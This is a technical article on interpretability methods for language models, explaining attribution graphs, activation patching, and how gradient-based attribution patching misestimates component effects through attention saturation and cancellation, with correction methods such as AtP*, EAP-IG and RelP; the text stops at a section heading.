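# Linear attribution approximations and pruning thresholds in attribution graphs

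## How a model's output is traced to its internal parts

Circuit tracing is a family of methods for explaining how a language model's internal computations produced its output. It is part of mechanistic interpretability, the branch of machine learning that tries to reverse-engineer trained neural networks. A researcher starts with a prompt and the model's answer, then looks for the internal parts that contributed to the answer and works out how they affect one another. The result is a circuit, a subset of the model's components and connections that the researcher claims produces the behaviour. Since 2025, several groups have presented their results as attribution graphs, which are diagrams for a single prompt with arrows running from the input tokens (words or pieces of words) through intermediate concepts to the predicted next token.

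The surest way to learn whether a part of a model matters is to change it, rerun the model and look at the output. Large models have too many parts to test each one this way, so researchers estimate most of the effects and test only a few. The estimates can be wrong, and some of the errors can't be seen in the finished graph because parts with wrongly low scores are left out.

### The parts of a transformer

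Most current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and sends it through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back in. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running total the residual stream. Each token position has its own stream, which at any depth is the token's original vector plus the output of every layer so far. Almost everything below depends on this, because one can separate the terms of a sum and measure what each one contributed.

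Attention layers move information between positions. Each consists of several attention heads that operate in parallel, and the output of one head at position $i$ is

$$\sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, x_j W_{OV}$$

where $x_j$ is the residual stream at position $j$, $W_{OV}$ is a fixed matrix, and $a_{ij}$ is the attention weight, the share of the head's attention at position $i$ that goes to position $j$. The calculation has two separable halves. The QK circuit (for "query" and "key") computes the weights: it compares the stream at position $i$ with the stream at each position up to and including $i$, then applies a softmax, a function that turns scores into positive shares adding up to one. The OV circuit ("output" and "value") determines what the head copies from a position once the weights are set. Elhage and colleagues noticed that if one records the weights on a real run and then treats them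 as constants, the rest of the head is linear, meaning that its output is a plain weighted sum of its inputs.

MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers operate on one position at a time. They multiply the stream by a matrix, pass each resulting number through a nonlinear function, and multiply the results by a second matrix. The numbers between the two matrices are the model's neurons.

A normalisation step before each layer rescales the vector, typically by dividing it by its standard deviation. The divisor depends on the whole vector, so a change in one component's output slightly rescales everything else. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* that this step is also linear if the divisor is held constant. After the last layer, one more matrix converts the stream at the final position into logits, one score for each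 token in the vocabulary, and a softmax turns them into probabilities.

Because that last matrix is linear, a researcher can split any logit into the amounts that each head, each MLP layer and the original token vector added to it. Ferrando and colleagues call this direct logit attribution. It takes little compute, and is exact if one also fixes the final normalisation, but it counts only what a component adds directly to the output. It misses, for example, any effect that a head in layer 3 has by changing the behaviour of a head in layer 9.

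### Activation patching on one example

To count indirect effects as well, researchers intervene on the model's internal parts. The standard example is indirect object identification, a task in which the prompt names two people, then mentions one of them again as the giver of something, and the model should predict the other name. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied this task in GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 attention heads. Across 100,000 such sentences, the model ranked the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time, and the right name's logit was higher by 3.56 on average. This logit difference is the usual measure of performance on the task.

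Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, illustrates the experiment with the prompt "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", where the answer is "Mary". In a second, "corrupted" prompt, Mary gives the bag and the answer is "John". Nanda runs the model on the first prompt and stores all its activations (every intermediate result). He then runs the model on the corrupted prompt, overwrites the residual stream at one layer and one position with the stored version, and lets the run continue. If the output shifts from "John" towards "Mary", the activation at that layer and position carried the information that distinguishes the two prompts. *PatchLens* (2026) summarizes the procedure as two prompts and three forward passes (complete runs of the model).

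In the early layers, only patches at the second mention of the giver's name change the answer, because the prompts differ only there. Around layers 7 and 8, the effect shifts to the final position without appearing at the words in between. So the information about which name is repeated moves directly from one position to the other at that depth. The experiment doesn't show how the model uses that information.

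This method is called activation patching. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) lists its other names as interchange intervention, causal tracing, resample ablation and causal mediation analysis. Copying an activation from the clean run into the corrupted one tests whether it is sufficient to restore the right answer. Copying from the corrupted run into the clean one tests whether the model loses the right answer without the original activation, which makes it a form of ablation, the removal of a component's contribution.

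Cruder forms of ablation set an output to zero or to its average over many prompts. Wang and colleagues found that zeroing gave noisy results, perhaps because later layers rely on the average output as a constant offset. They instead used averages over similar sentences with three unrelated names, which kept the grammar but removed the information about who was who.

The circuit found with these tools has 26 heads and covers about 1.1% of all pairs of a head and a token position. Some heads detect that a name has occurred twice. Others, the "S-Inhibition Heads", use that signal to change the attention weights of other heads, steering their attention away from the repeated name. "Name Mover Heads" then copy whichever name they still attend to into the output. To check such a circuit, researchers ablate everything outside it and test whether the rest still does the task as well as the full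 model, a property called faithfulness.

Patching takes a lot of compute because every patch needs its own forward pass. The prompt above has 14 tokens and GPT-2 small has 144 heads, so patching each head at each position takes about 2,000 passes, and patching each neuron takes over half a million. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) gives a figure of 2.7 billion neuron activations for a 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla 70B, a large model from DeepMind. A careful study would repeat the sweep over many prompt pairs. Finding circuits also requires patching the connections between components, which takes even more compute.

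### Features, transcoders and error nodes

Heads and neurons also have a drawback as units of explanation. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) argue that a neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts, which makes a circuit of neurons hard to interpret. They instead use features, which are learned directions that are active on few inputs and often match something a person can name, such as the word "digital" or an impending mention of a sport.

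The features come from a transcoder, a second network trained to take the same input as an MLP layer and reproduce its output. Training rewards accuracy and penalises having many features active at once. Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature takes its input at one layer and can contribute to the reconstructed MLP output of that layer and all later ones. Their largest for an 18-layer research model has 10 million features, with about 88 active per token on average.

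Replacing the MLP layers with the transcoder produces an imperfect copy of the model, called the replacement model. On a test set of prompts that the original answered correctly but without great confidence, the replacement model gave the same top token half the time. Errors in early layers compound in later ones. The graphs therefore describe a closer copy, the local replacement model, which Ameisen and colleagues build separately for each prompt. They run the original model, hold its attention weights and normalisation divisors constant, and add back whatever the transcoder failed to reconstruct at each layer and position.

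On that one prompt, the local replacement model reproduces the original model's activations and logits exactly. It would do so even with a poor transcoder, because the corrections make up for whatever the transcoder gets wrong. The match is therefore no evidence that the two models reach the answer in the same way. Testing that requires perturbing both models and comparing their responses.

In a graph, the corrections appear as error nodes. They have outgoing arrows, because the missing part of an MLP output affects later layers, but no incoming ones, because nobody knows what produced it, so tracing backward stops at them. On one prompt, a request for malware disguised by scrambled spelling and capitals, nearly all the nodes over the scrambled words were error nodes, and Ameisen and colleagues could not trace where the model's refusal came from. Error nodes still allow the contributions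 to a node to add up properly. In an earlier version of the method, described in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024), they do so only if the transcoders are assumed to make no errors.

### The graph for an acronym

One of the published graphs shows how the 18-layer model continues the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", a single token that completes the acronym. The nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error nodes and the candidate outputs. Each arrow's weight is the amount its source contributes directly to its target on this run.

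Three main paths lead to the answer, one each from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Features for the word "Analytics", for example, feed features that promote an A in the second place of an acronym. These feed features for "DA" followed by another letter, then features for "DAG" as a whole, and finally the logit. Each word also has a direct arrow to the logit, which represents information that attention heads carry there without passing through another feature. Other features indicate that the text is inside an acronym and that the N is already written. Ameisen and colleagues grouped similar features by hand to produce this simplified version of a much messier graph.

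The researchers then tested this explanation by reversing the sign of a group of features in the original model. Reversing the features for a word suppressed the features for its initial, and the "DA" group responded to both "Digital" and "Analytics", as expected from the graph. These results are decent evidence for the paths in the diagram. However, the researchers held the attention weights fixed during these tests, so they could not have detected an effect that works by redirecting attention.

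The word "National" has almost no influence in the attribution graph, although the model must avoid repeating its initial. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the word acts mainly by changing where the attention heads attend, which the graph cannot represent.

### Three shortcuts, and two uses of the gradient

Researchers use three shortcuts to get from billions of possible experiments to a readable diagram. First, they replace interventions with linear estimates computed from gradients. A gradient is the rate at which an output changes as an internal value changes, and a single backward pass through the model gives the gradients for all the internal values. Second, they freeze the nonlinear steps, attention and normalisation, so that the contributions add up. Third, they prune the graph, keeping only the nodes and arrows with the most influence on the output.

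Gradients have two different uses in this work. One is attribution patching, Nanda's fast substitute for activation patching, which predicts the result of patching a component without running the experiment. The estimate is the difference between the component's activations on two prompts, multiplied by the gradient. Nanda puts the speedup at about 30,000 times for all the heads of GPT-2 XL on a 100-token prompt. Activation patching gives the true value, and the estimate differs from it wherever the model's response is nonlinear.

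An attribution graph covers a single prompt. It uses the gradient, computed with the nonlinear steps frozen, to divide a feature's input on that prompt among its sources, rather than to predict the result of an experiment. *DifFRACT* (2026), which adapts the method to image-generating models, explains that the division is exact because it applies to the feature's input before the activation threshold, and that input is a plain sum in the local replacement model.

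Attributions that add up exactly can still mislead about causes. Suppose a feature activates only when its input exceeds 6, and on some prompt it receives 5 from one source and 4 from another. Its activation is 9, and the split into 5 and 4 is correct. But removing the smaller source lowers the input to 5, which is below the threshold, so the activation falls from 9 to zero, not by just the 4 attributed to that source.

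Pruning is then based on these shares. With the default settings of Ameisen and colleagues, the remaining nodes account for roughly 80% of the total influence on the output, and the graph has about 10 times fewer nodes and 500 times fewer arrows. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) adopted the same 80% default in the open-source library *circuit-tracer*, so many users of open models such as Gemma and Llama will see graphs pruned to this level. Features can also be left out before pruning. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), a study of Qwen-3 models with up to 14 billion parameters, computed contributions for at most the 7,500 most influential features per graph, on the grounds that the rest were unlikely to be important.

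Dropping low-scoring components is usually sensible, but the scores measure shares of influence, while a model's choice of output depends on which logit is highest. When two candidates are nearly level, a small contribution can decide between them. A component is decision-relevant if removing it changes which output the model gives, even if its score is small. A false negative occurs when the method scores a component near zero although it has a real causal effect. This could happen with the S-Inhibition Heads, because a graph with frozen attention would leave out their effect on the Name Mover Heads' attention. It therefore matters what the three shortcuts leave out, and whether any of it decides the model's output.

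## Attribution patching and where it departs from activation patching

Because attribution patching predicts the result of activation patching from a slope, it can be badly wrong where the model's response bends.

### The estimate

Let $a$ be a component's activation on the prompt under study, and $a + d$ its activation on the contrasting prompt. Let $M(a)$ be the quantity of interest, such as the difference between two logits, as a function of that one activation. Activation patching gives the true effect of replacing one with the other:

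$$\Delta = M(a+d) - M(a)$$

Close up, a smooth curve looks like its tangent line, so for a small $d$ one can use the first-order estimate

$$\hat{\Delta} = \nabla M(a) \cdot d$$

where the gradient $\nabla M(a)$ lists how fast $M$ changes with each number in $a$, and the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up. If the activation is a single number, the estimate is just slope times distance.

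Two forward passes, one on each prompt, and one backward pass give the estimates for every component.

Attribution patching takes the slope from the run that receives the patch. Nanda inserts clean activations into the corrupted run, while Kramár and colleagues insert corrupted activations into the clean run. The slope usually differs between the two runs, so the choice of run can change a component's score.

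The estimated effects of all the heads in one layer also sum to the estimated effect of that attention layer, because the patch to the layer is the sum of the patches to its heads. True effects need not add up this way. The estimates can't be summed across layers, because a head in layer 8 partly repeats the effect of a head in layer 7 that feeds it.

### From heads to edges

Nanda developed attribution patching in an unfinished project at Anthropic and published it as a way to generate hypotheses for slower techniques to test. Kramár and colleagues trace the formula to earlier work, from 2016 and 2017, on shrinking neural networks by deleting their least useful parts.

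Nanda compared the estimates with exact patching on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small. They were close for the outputs of single heads, for the queries, keys and values inside them, and for most whole layers, but poor for the full residual stream and the first MLP layer. He suspects that the first MLP layer works as an extension of the token embeddings, where a point halfway between two words' embeddings may not mean anything.

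Attribution patching is inaccurate on the residual stream partly because of normalisation. Suppose the stream is $(1, 0)$ and the patch replaces it with $(0, 1)$. Both vectors have length 1, so rescaling to length 1 leaves them unchanged and the true change is $(-1, 1)$. But stretching a vector doesn't change its rescaled version, so the gradient of the rescaling step is zero along the stream's current direction. The estimated change is therefore $(0, 1)$, which includes what the patch adds but omits what it removes. Patching a smaller component, such as a single head's output, mostly avoids this problem because that output rarely points along the whole stream.

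In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) extended the method to the connections between components. An edge from head A to head B stands for A's contribution to B's input. Since B's input is a sum of such contributions, the gradient for the edge equals the gradient for B's whole input, and one backward pass still gives the gradients for every edge. The edge's score is the change in A's output between the two prompts, multiplied by that gradient. They averaged the scores over many prompt pairs and kept the edges with the largest absolute values.

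"Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery" compares edge attribution patching with ACDC (Automated Circuit Discovery), an earlier algorithm that activation-patches edges one at a time and deletes those that hardly matter. It measures how well each method recovers circuits that researchers had already worked out by hand for three tasks: indirect-object identification, completing the documentation of a Python function, and "greater-than", in which the model must continue a phrase like "from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. Edge attribution patching did best on two of the tasks and on average across all three, while ACDC with one of its two metrics did best on the remaining task.

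### A poor fit and a good circuit

This result is surprising because ACDC uses exact patching, which the gradient method only approximates. To see whether high accuracy explained the result, Syed and colleagues compared the estimated and exact effects of the edges on the documentation task in a small four-layer model. They found that the approximation was not very accurate, with an $R^2$ of only 0.27, meaning that a straight-line fit to one set of effects explained 27% of the variation in the other.

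The best-fitting line had a slope of 0.531 and an $R^2$ of 0.27. With that $R^2$, a slope near 0.53 is what one gets when the two sets of scores are about equally spread out and disagree a lot about individual edges. The researchers took the slope to mean that the estimates were about twice as large as the true effects, but this overstates the regularity, because $R^2$ would be 1 if every estimate were exactly double.

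A method can recover a circuit well despite a weak fit, because $R^2$ depends on the sizes of the scores, whereas recovery depends only on which edges are selected. Suppose four of ten edges matter, each with a true effect of 1, and the other six have no effect. A method that scores the four at 1, 1, 1 and 20, and the rest at zero, has an $R^2$ of 0.23 but still selects the right four.

Syed and colleagues found that the worst outliers they examined were overestimates, and all started at the model's embeddings. When they moved one of these edges gradually from its clean to its corrupted value, the output changed quickly at first and then levelled off, which seems to be why the estimate based on the initial slope was too large. Overestimates raise an edge's rank, so they can let in a few wrong edges but don't hide many right ones. On the indirect-object task, only six edges outside the known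 circuit scored beyond ±0.25.

The benchmark measures agreement with a circuit that people found by hand, not with exact patching, and Syed and colleagues acknowledge that such circuits are imperfect. ACDC deletes edges in sequence using a threshold, so it can miss the target circuit even when each measurement is accurate. Exact patching still added information on the documentation task, where running ACDC on the edges that the gradient method had kept gave better results than the gradient method alone.

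### Saturated attention

Overestimates are fairly harmless if a researcher goes on to test the top candidates. Underestimates are worse, and attention produces them systematically.

If only one position's score changes, an attention head's softmax reduces to a sigmoid, $p = 1/(1+e^{-s})$, where $p$ is the weight on that position and $s$ is its score relative to all the others combined. The sigmoid's slope is $p(1-p)$, which is largest at $p = 0.5$ and almost zero when $p$ is near 0 or 1. Researchers call these flat regions saturated.

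A head that attends firmly to one position might have $s = 6$ and $p = 0.9975$. On the contrasting prompt, $s = -6$ and the head barely attends to that position. Patching therefore changes $s$ by $-12$. The slope at $s = 6$ is 0.00247, so the estimated change in attention is about $-0.03$. The true change is about $-0.995$, so the estimate misses 97% of the effect.

| Score $s$ before and after the patch | Estimated change in $p$ | True change in $p$ |
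|---|---|---|
| 6 to −6 | −0.030 | −0.995 |
| 6 to 0 | −0.015 | −0.498 |
| 0 to −6 | −1.500 | −0.498 |
| 0.5 to −0.5 | −0.235 | −0.245 |

The last row is the favourable case because the change is small and in the steep middle of the curve. The third row starts in the middle and ends on the flat part, so the estimate is too large, and impossible for a weight that must stay between 0 and 1. Nanda pointed out that patches starting from a saturated value produce underestimates, while patches ending at one produce overestimates. He considers the overestimates much less of a problem.

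The small slope affects everything that reaches the output through that attention weight. By the chain rule, the gradient for the head's query is a product of slopes along the path, so one factor of 0.0025 makes the product tiny even if the output depends strongly on where the head attends. The method is therefore most likely to miss the query and key of a head that attends almost entirely to one position.

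Kramár and colleagues found this in Pythia-12B, an open 12-billion-parameter model. They prompted it for the country Barcelona is in, and used a contrasting prompt for the country Beijing is in. They ranked each head's queries, keys, values and outputs at each position, once by true effect and once by estimated effect. Many with large true effects ranked far lower by estimate. These were mostly keys and queries, and for many of them the patch had substantially changed an attention weight. Saturation of a head's softmax doesn't affect its values and outputs because they don't enter that softmax.

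The output measure can be saturated too. A token's log probability barely responds to its logit when the model already gives the token a probability of 99.9%, though the difference between two logits doesn't flatten this way. KL divergence, which measures how far the patched model's output distribution is from the original, is an extreme case of saturation. It equals zero when nothing has changed and can't go lower, so its slope at the starting point is zero. Syed and colleagues note that attribution patching then gives every component a score of zero.

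### Effects that cancel

Kramár and colleagues found that false negatives can also arise when a component's direct effect on the output and its indirect effect through later layers have opposite signs.

Suppose a neuron's direct effect is $+1.00$ and its indirect effect is $-0.90$, so its total effect is $0.10$. The gradient estimates the direct effect correctly but overstates the indirect effect by 10%, as $-0.99$. The estimated total is then $0.01$, so a 10% error in the indirect effect has removed 90% of the neuron's score. Understating the indirect effect by 10% would instead give a total of $0.19$, which would move the neuron up the list, where a follow-up test could correct the estimate.

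A change to the backward pass had fixed some of the false negatives among Pythia-12B's neurons. As evidence, Kramár and colleagues looked at the ratio of direct to total effect for the three worst of these. For two of them the ratios were 5.35 and 12.2, compared with a median of 0.77 among components with any direct effect. A neuron whose direct effect is 12 times its total effect must have an indirect effect that cancels nearly all of the direct one. The third neuron had no direct effect, so if cancellation explains that case, it must have been between two indirect paths. Three neurons are a small sample, but the mechanism is arithmetic, so it should occur wherever large effects nearly balance.

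Cancellation depends on the pair of prompts, so averaging over many pairs reduces the problem, as Kramár and colleagues found. Studies of a single prompt are more vulnerable to it.

Saturation and cancellation can both leave an important component with a score near zero, making it look the same as the thousands that do nothing. Kramár and colleagues, like Nanda, therefore worry more about false negatives than false positives. In their procedure, a researcher computes all the estimates, then activation-patches components one by one from the top of the ranked list. Ruling out a false positive takes one extra forward pass, but finding a false negative means patching much further down the list, which the estimates were supposed to avoid.

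### The size of the error

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, give a general account of the error. The first-order estimate is the beginning of a Taylor series, so the error consists of the terms it leaves out:

$$\Delta - \hat{\Delta} = \tfrac{1}{2}\, d^{\top} H d + \Phi(d)$$

$H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of $M$, which describes how the gradient changes as the activation changes. The quadratic term $\tfrac{1}{2} d^{\top} H d$ corrects for constant curvature, and the remainder $\Phi(d)$ accounts for changes in the curvature. The remainder shrinks with the cube of the patch's size, so the quadratic term dominates it for small patches.

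One can compute the quadratic term without running the patch. Zhang and Wang use it to define a reliability score:

$$\tilde{R} = \frac{|d^{\top} H d|}{2\,|\hat{\Delta}|}$$

This score is the size of the leading omitted term relative to the estimate. A score near zero suggests the estimate is sound. A score around 1 means the omitted term is about as large as the estimate and could double or cancel it.

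For the saturated head above, with $s$ going from 6 to $-6$, the quadratic term is about $-0.177$ and the estimate is $-0.030$, so $\tilde{R}$ is about 6, which clearly indicates that the estimate is unreliable. However, adding the quadratic term only brings the estimate to $-0.21$, while the true change is $-0.995$. Most of the error is in the remainder after the quadratic term, because the patch crosses the entire curve.

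It gives mixed results as a detector. Zhang and Wang used it to look for estimates that were off by more than 50% among 3,600 heads and neurons in Pythia-410M. A threshold of 0.3 caught 89% of them, but it flagged 40% of all components, and only 36% of the flagged components had errors that large. Accuracy was much better in several models when they excluded the quarter of components with the smallest patches or the smallest true effects. That is encouraging for finding false negatives, because their true effects are by definition not small.

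### Where the curvature comes from

Zhang and Wang conclude that most of the error in attribution patching comes from how the rest of the network responds to the patch. Across three model families, the curvature of the output through the whole downstream network was 2 to 66 times the local curvature $f''(z)$ of a neuron's nonlinear function $f$ at its input $z$, and the correlation between the two was just 0.04. Local curvature is easy to compute and can be used to correct each neuron without considering the rest of the model, but these corrections gave errors above 750%, worse than making no correction.

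This is convincing for attention heads because each head's patched output enters the residual stream through a fixed matrix, so any nonlinearity must arise later.

For neurons the evidence is less clear. By the chain rule, the full curvature is

$$\frac{d^2M}{dz^2} = f''(z)\,\frac{dM}{df} + f'(z)^2\,\frac{d^2M}{df^2}$$

The local correction they tested uses $f''(z)$ but omits the factor $dM/df$, which converts a change in the neuron's output into a change in $M$, so some of the mismatch may be a matter of scale. Their measurements in Pythia-410M also suggest that most of the error for these neurons arises in the nonlinear function. The median error was 35.2% when they took each neuron's value before the function and 4.3% when they took it after. As Kramár and colleagues note, this choice makes no difference to an actual intervention, because setting a neuron's input also sets its output.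 A researcher can therefore avoid most of the error by applying the estimate to the neuron's output.

The error also varies with the task. Zhang and Wang measured the average error for the five heads with the largest true effects on each task, as a share of the range of true effects. This error was 15–22% for indirect-object identification and 42–69% for factual completion, with five models tested on each task. Nanda had guessed that the method would do badly on tasks that depend heavily on MLP layers, as earlier research suggests factual recall does.

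Zhang and Wang tested attribution patching on about 2,500 learned features in each of two layers of GPT-2. Its estimates correlated with the true effects at 0.9996 or higher. A single feature is usually a very small part of the residual stream, so its effect is close to linear. This result supports feature-based methods, but such a high correlation mostly reflects the few features with large effects and could hide errors among the rest.

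### The case of L4H11

The clearest published example of a false negative is head 11 in layer 4 of GPT-2 small (L4H11), one of the heads that detect a repeated name in the indirect-object circuit. When Zhang and Wang patched all 144 heads on 50 prompts, L4H11 had a true effect of 0.765, the seventh largest. Attribution patching estimated its effect at 0.174 and ranked it 27th, so a researcher who kept only the top 20 heads by that estimate would have left it out.

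The reliability score for L4H11 is 1.32, which would have flagged the head. Adding the quadratic term raises the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th. The estimate still differs from the true effect by 0.361, more than the 0.230 that the quadratic term added. As in the sigmoid example, the patch is large enough that the remainder is bigger than the supposedly dominant term. L4H11 is early in the model and affects the output largely by changing where later heads attend, so its gradient probably passes through several softmaxes.

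Errors this large are concentrated in a few components. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) found that four components accounted for 80% of the total error in GPT-2. A component's error also tended to have the same sign across prompts from the same task, so averaging over more prompts won't remove it.

### Whether the ranking is enough

A common defence of attribution patching is that the exact values don't matter, because researchers only use them to decide what to look at next. Kramár and colleagues judged the method on this basis, measuring how many forward passes it took to find and confirm the components with the largest true effects. They presented no evidence on how close the estimates were in size. By their measure, attribution patching easily beat the alternatives they tried, such as patching random groups of components and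 working out which members were responsible. It needed considerably fewer passes to find 90% of the top components than to find all of them, so only a small minority were badly misranked.

Zhang and Wang tested the ranking of attention heads more directly. They report Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 if two rankings agree on the order of every pair and 0 if they agree no more often than chance. It ranged from 0.35, which means that about 68% of pairs are in the right order, to 0.72, which means about 86% are. But most pairs consist of two heads that hardly matter, so $\tau$ is a poor measure of agreement near the top of the ranking. The table below lists $\tau$ alongside the share of the true top five and top ten heads that also appear in the estimated top five and top ten, averaged over prompts.

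| Model and task | Kendall's $\tau$ | Top 5 recovered | Top 10 recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, factual completion | 0.72 | 47% | 49% |
| GPT-2, greater-than | 0.69 | 70% | 50% |
| Gemma-2-2B, indirect object | 0.65 | 87% | 88% |
| Pythia-410M, greater-than | 0.58 | 74% | 62% |
| GPT-2, indirect object | 0.57 | 88% | 93% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, indirect object | 0.41 | 78% | 86% |
| Pythia-410M, indirect object | 0.35 | 82% | 70% |

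The overall correlation is a poor predictor of how many top heads are recovered at the cut-off. The task with the highest $\tau$ has the worst recovery, with more than half of the top five heads missing on a typical prompt, while the task with the lowest $\tau$ recovers 82% of them. One reason may be that Zhang and Wang calculated $\tau$ after averaging each head's scores over all the prompts, which smooths out errors on individual prompts, whereas explaining a single output requires the ranking for that prompt.

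High overlap between the estimated and true top heads can also hide the loss of an important head. When Zhang and Wang averaged the scores on GPT-2's indirect-object task, the estimated top 26 heads included 25 of the true top 26. The missing head must be L4H11, which ranked 7th by true effect and 27th by estimate. It is also the only head missing from the estimated top 15 and top 20, so the overlap at all three cut-offs is 93–96% despite its absence.

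The defence works much better if the researcher tests a long list of candidates. Someone who activation-patched the top 30 of the 144 heads would have found L4H11. In Gemma-2-9B, Zhang and colleagues ran exact patches on a few hundred of up to 14,336 neurons in a layer, chosen mainly by estimated effect, and recovered nearly all of the ten with the largest true effects. Correcting the remaining estimates lowered the overall error but did not necessarily improve this recall, so estimating effect sizes accurately and producing a useful shortlist are partly separate goals. The ranking is good enough for deciding what to test first, but much less reliable for ruling out components without testing them.

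Effect sizes do matter for some questions, however, such as whether removing a component could change the model's answer. Suppose the right answer leads by a logit difference of 0.5. A component with an estimated effect of 0.17 appears too weak to reverse that lead, but if its true effect is 0.77, as the error for L4H11 would allow, removing it could change the answer.

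## Methods that correct the gradient estimate

Researchers can check attribution patching's estimates by running exact patches, but only on a small share of a large model's components. Since 2024, several groups have tried to improve the estimates for all components at once. These groups target different errors and disagree about what a correct score would be.

### AtP*: recomputing the softmax and blocking layers

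Kramár and colleagues developed AtP* by adding two corrections to attribution patching, one for saturated attention and one for effects that cancel.

The first repair relies on the softmax being cheap to compute. Patching a query or key changes the head's attention weights, and the new weights then change the rest of the run. Attribution patching estimates both stages with the gradient. AtP* computes the first stage exactly and estimates only the second:

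$$\hat{\Delta}_{QK} = (p' - p) \cdot \nabla_p M$$

Here $p$ is the list of attention weights on the original run, and $p'$ is the list after swapping in the patched query or key. For the saturated head whose score falls from 6 to −6, AtP* uses the true change in attention weight, −0.995, instead of the gradient estimate of −0.030. Doing this for every query and key takes less compute than two forward passes. In Pythia-12B, this correction greatly reduced false negatives among attention components.

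However, this correction only covers a head's own queries and keys. If an early head works by changing where a later head attends, the early head's gradient still passes through the later head's saturated softmax. AtP* should then find the later head's query, but the early head's score could remain far too low. This is probably why L4H11 in GPT-2 small is so badly underestimated.

The second repair, GradDrop, recomputes the gradients once per layer, each time blocking every path through that layer, and then averages the absolute values of the estimates. The neuron from the cancellation example has an estimated direct effect of 1.00 and an estimated indirect effect of −0.99. If it is in a 12-layer model and its indirect effect passes entirely through one later layer, blocking that layer gives an estimate of 1.00, blocking the neuron's own layer gives zero, and blocking each of the other ten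 leaves the ordinary estimate of 0.01. GradDrop divides the sum, 1.10, by 11, one less than the number of layers, so the neuron's score rises to 0.10. This moves the neuron up the list, but the score no longer estimates the size of its effect.

GradDrop is the change that recovered the missed neurons in Pythia-12B. It needs one backward pass per layer, and this upfront computation made AtP* score worse than the softmax repair alone on Kramár and colleagues' overall measure of efficiency. To check for anything AtP* still misses, they also proposed patching random groups of the low-ranked components and using the results to put a statistical bound on the size of any remaining false negative.

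### Averaging the gradient along a path

Integrated gradients, a technique from 2017, deals with flat spots by measuring the slope at several points between the two activations. For a smooth $M$, the full average gives the exact effect:

$$\Delta = \int_0^1 \nabla M(a + td) \cdot d \; dt$$

Averaging the slope at a few points is often enough. For the saturated head, scores of 6, 3.6, 1.2, −1.2 and −3.6 give an estimate of −0.984, close to the true value of −0.995.

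However, each component needs its own path. Zhang and Wang calculate that using ten points on the path for each of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B would take 10,240 backward passes per prompt, or about 25 GPU-days per task.

*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) introduced a much faster version, edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG). It blends the token embeddings of the two prompts in several proportions, runs the model on each blend, and averages the resulting gradients for all edges at once. Five blends were enough, so EAP-IG takes about five times as long as plain edge attribution patching. It also works with KL divergence, whose gradient is zero on the original prompt but not on the blends. Both methods still need a contrasting prompt that lines up with the original, as *Beyond Patching* (2026) points out.

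Using more blends does not make EAP-IG converge to the effect of patching one edge alone, because everything in the model changes together along this path. Hanna and colleagues therefore judged the method by the circuits it produced. They ran GPT-2 small on six tasks, replaced every edge outside the circuit with its value from the contrasting prompt, and measured how much of the model's performance remained. EAP-IG's circuits performed at least as well as those from plain gradients. The largest gaps were on naming a word's category and on subject–verb agreement, where the plain method's circuits were useless with fewer than 1,000 edges, partly because they lacked the edge from the embeddings to the first MLP layer. On indirect-object identification, circuits from both methods levelled off at about 60% of the model's performance, while circuits based on exact patching passed 80%.

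Surprisingly, EAP-IG was not clearly better than the plain method at estimating the effects of edges. Its total error was only slightly smaller, and its ranking of all the edges agreed less well with the exact ranking. It matched the exact ranking better only among roughly the top 50 edges. Its circuits seem to be better because it scores a few crucial edges correctly.

Hanna and colleagues also tried averaging two gradients, one from each prompt, and EAP-IG beat this on only one of the six tasks. The two-point average can't improve the estimate for a head that switches from one saturated extreme to the other, because the gradient is equally small at both. For scores of 6 and −6, the estimate is still −0.030. So such heads are probably not the main reason EAP-IG does better.

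### RelP: holding the nonlinear parts constant

Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, keep the formula for attribution patching but replace the gradient with coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older technique for dividing a network's output among its parts. The backward pass follows rules meant to keep the total amount of credit the same from layer to layer. In a transformer, most of these rules amount to treating something as a constant:

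- The normalisation divisor and the attention weights keep their values from the original run.
- An activation function such as GELU, which is $z\,\Phi(z)$, becomes multiplication by the fixed number $\Phi(z)$.
- Where an MLP layer multiplies two signals together, each receives half the credit.

Holding the divisor constant corrects the estimate in the earlier normalisation example, where a patch replaces a residual stream of $(1, 0)$ with $(0, 1)$ and the gradient omits what the patch removes. With the divisor held at 1, the estimate equals the true change, $(-1, 1)$. If the two vectors had different lengths, the estimate would not be exact, but it would still include what the patch removes.

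RelP needs no more passes than attribution patching. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared both methods with exact patching on 100 indirect-object prompt pairs in eight models. RelP's improvement over attribution patching was largest for the residual stream and MLP outputs. For MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, the correlation with exact patching was 0.956 for RelP and 0.006 for attribution patching. For feature circuits in Pythia-70M, RelP was about as faithful as integrated gradients and took less compute.

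With a correlation of only 0.006, the plain estimates were useless for that purpose, so RelP is a real improvement. But the comparison with exact patching covers only one task, and a high correlation can again hide errors among components with smaller effects. RelP also worsens the false negatives that saturation causes. It holds the attention weights constant, so a query or key gets a score of exactly zero, and a head that works by redirecting later heads gets no credit for doing so.

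### GIM: gradients for several changes at once

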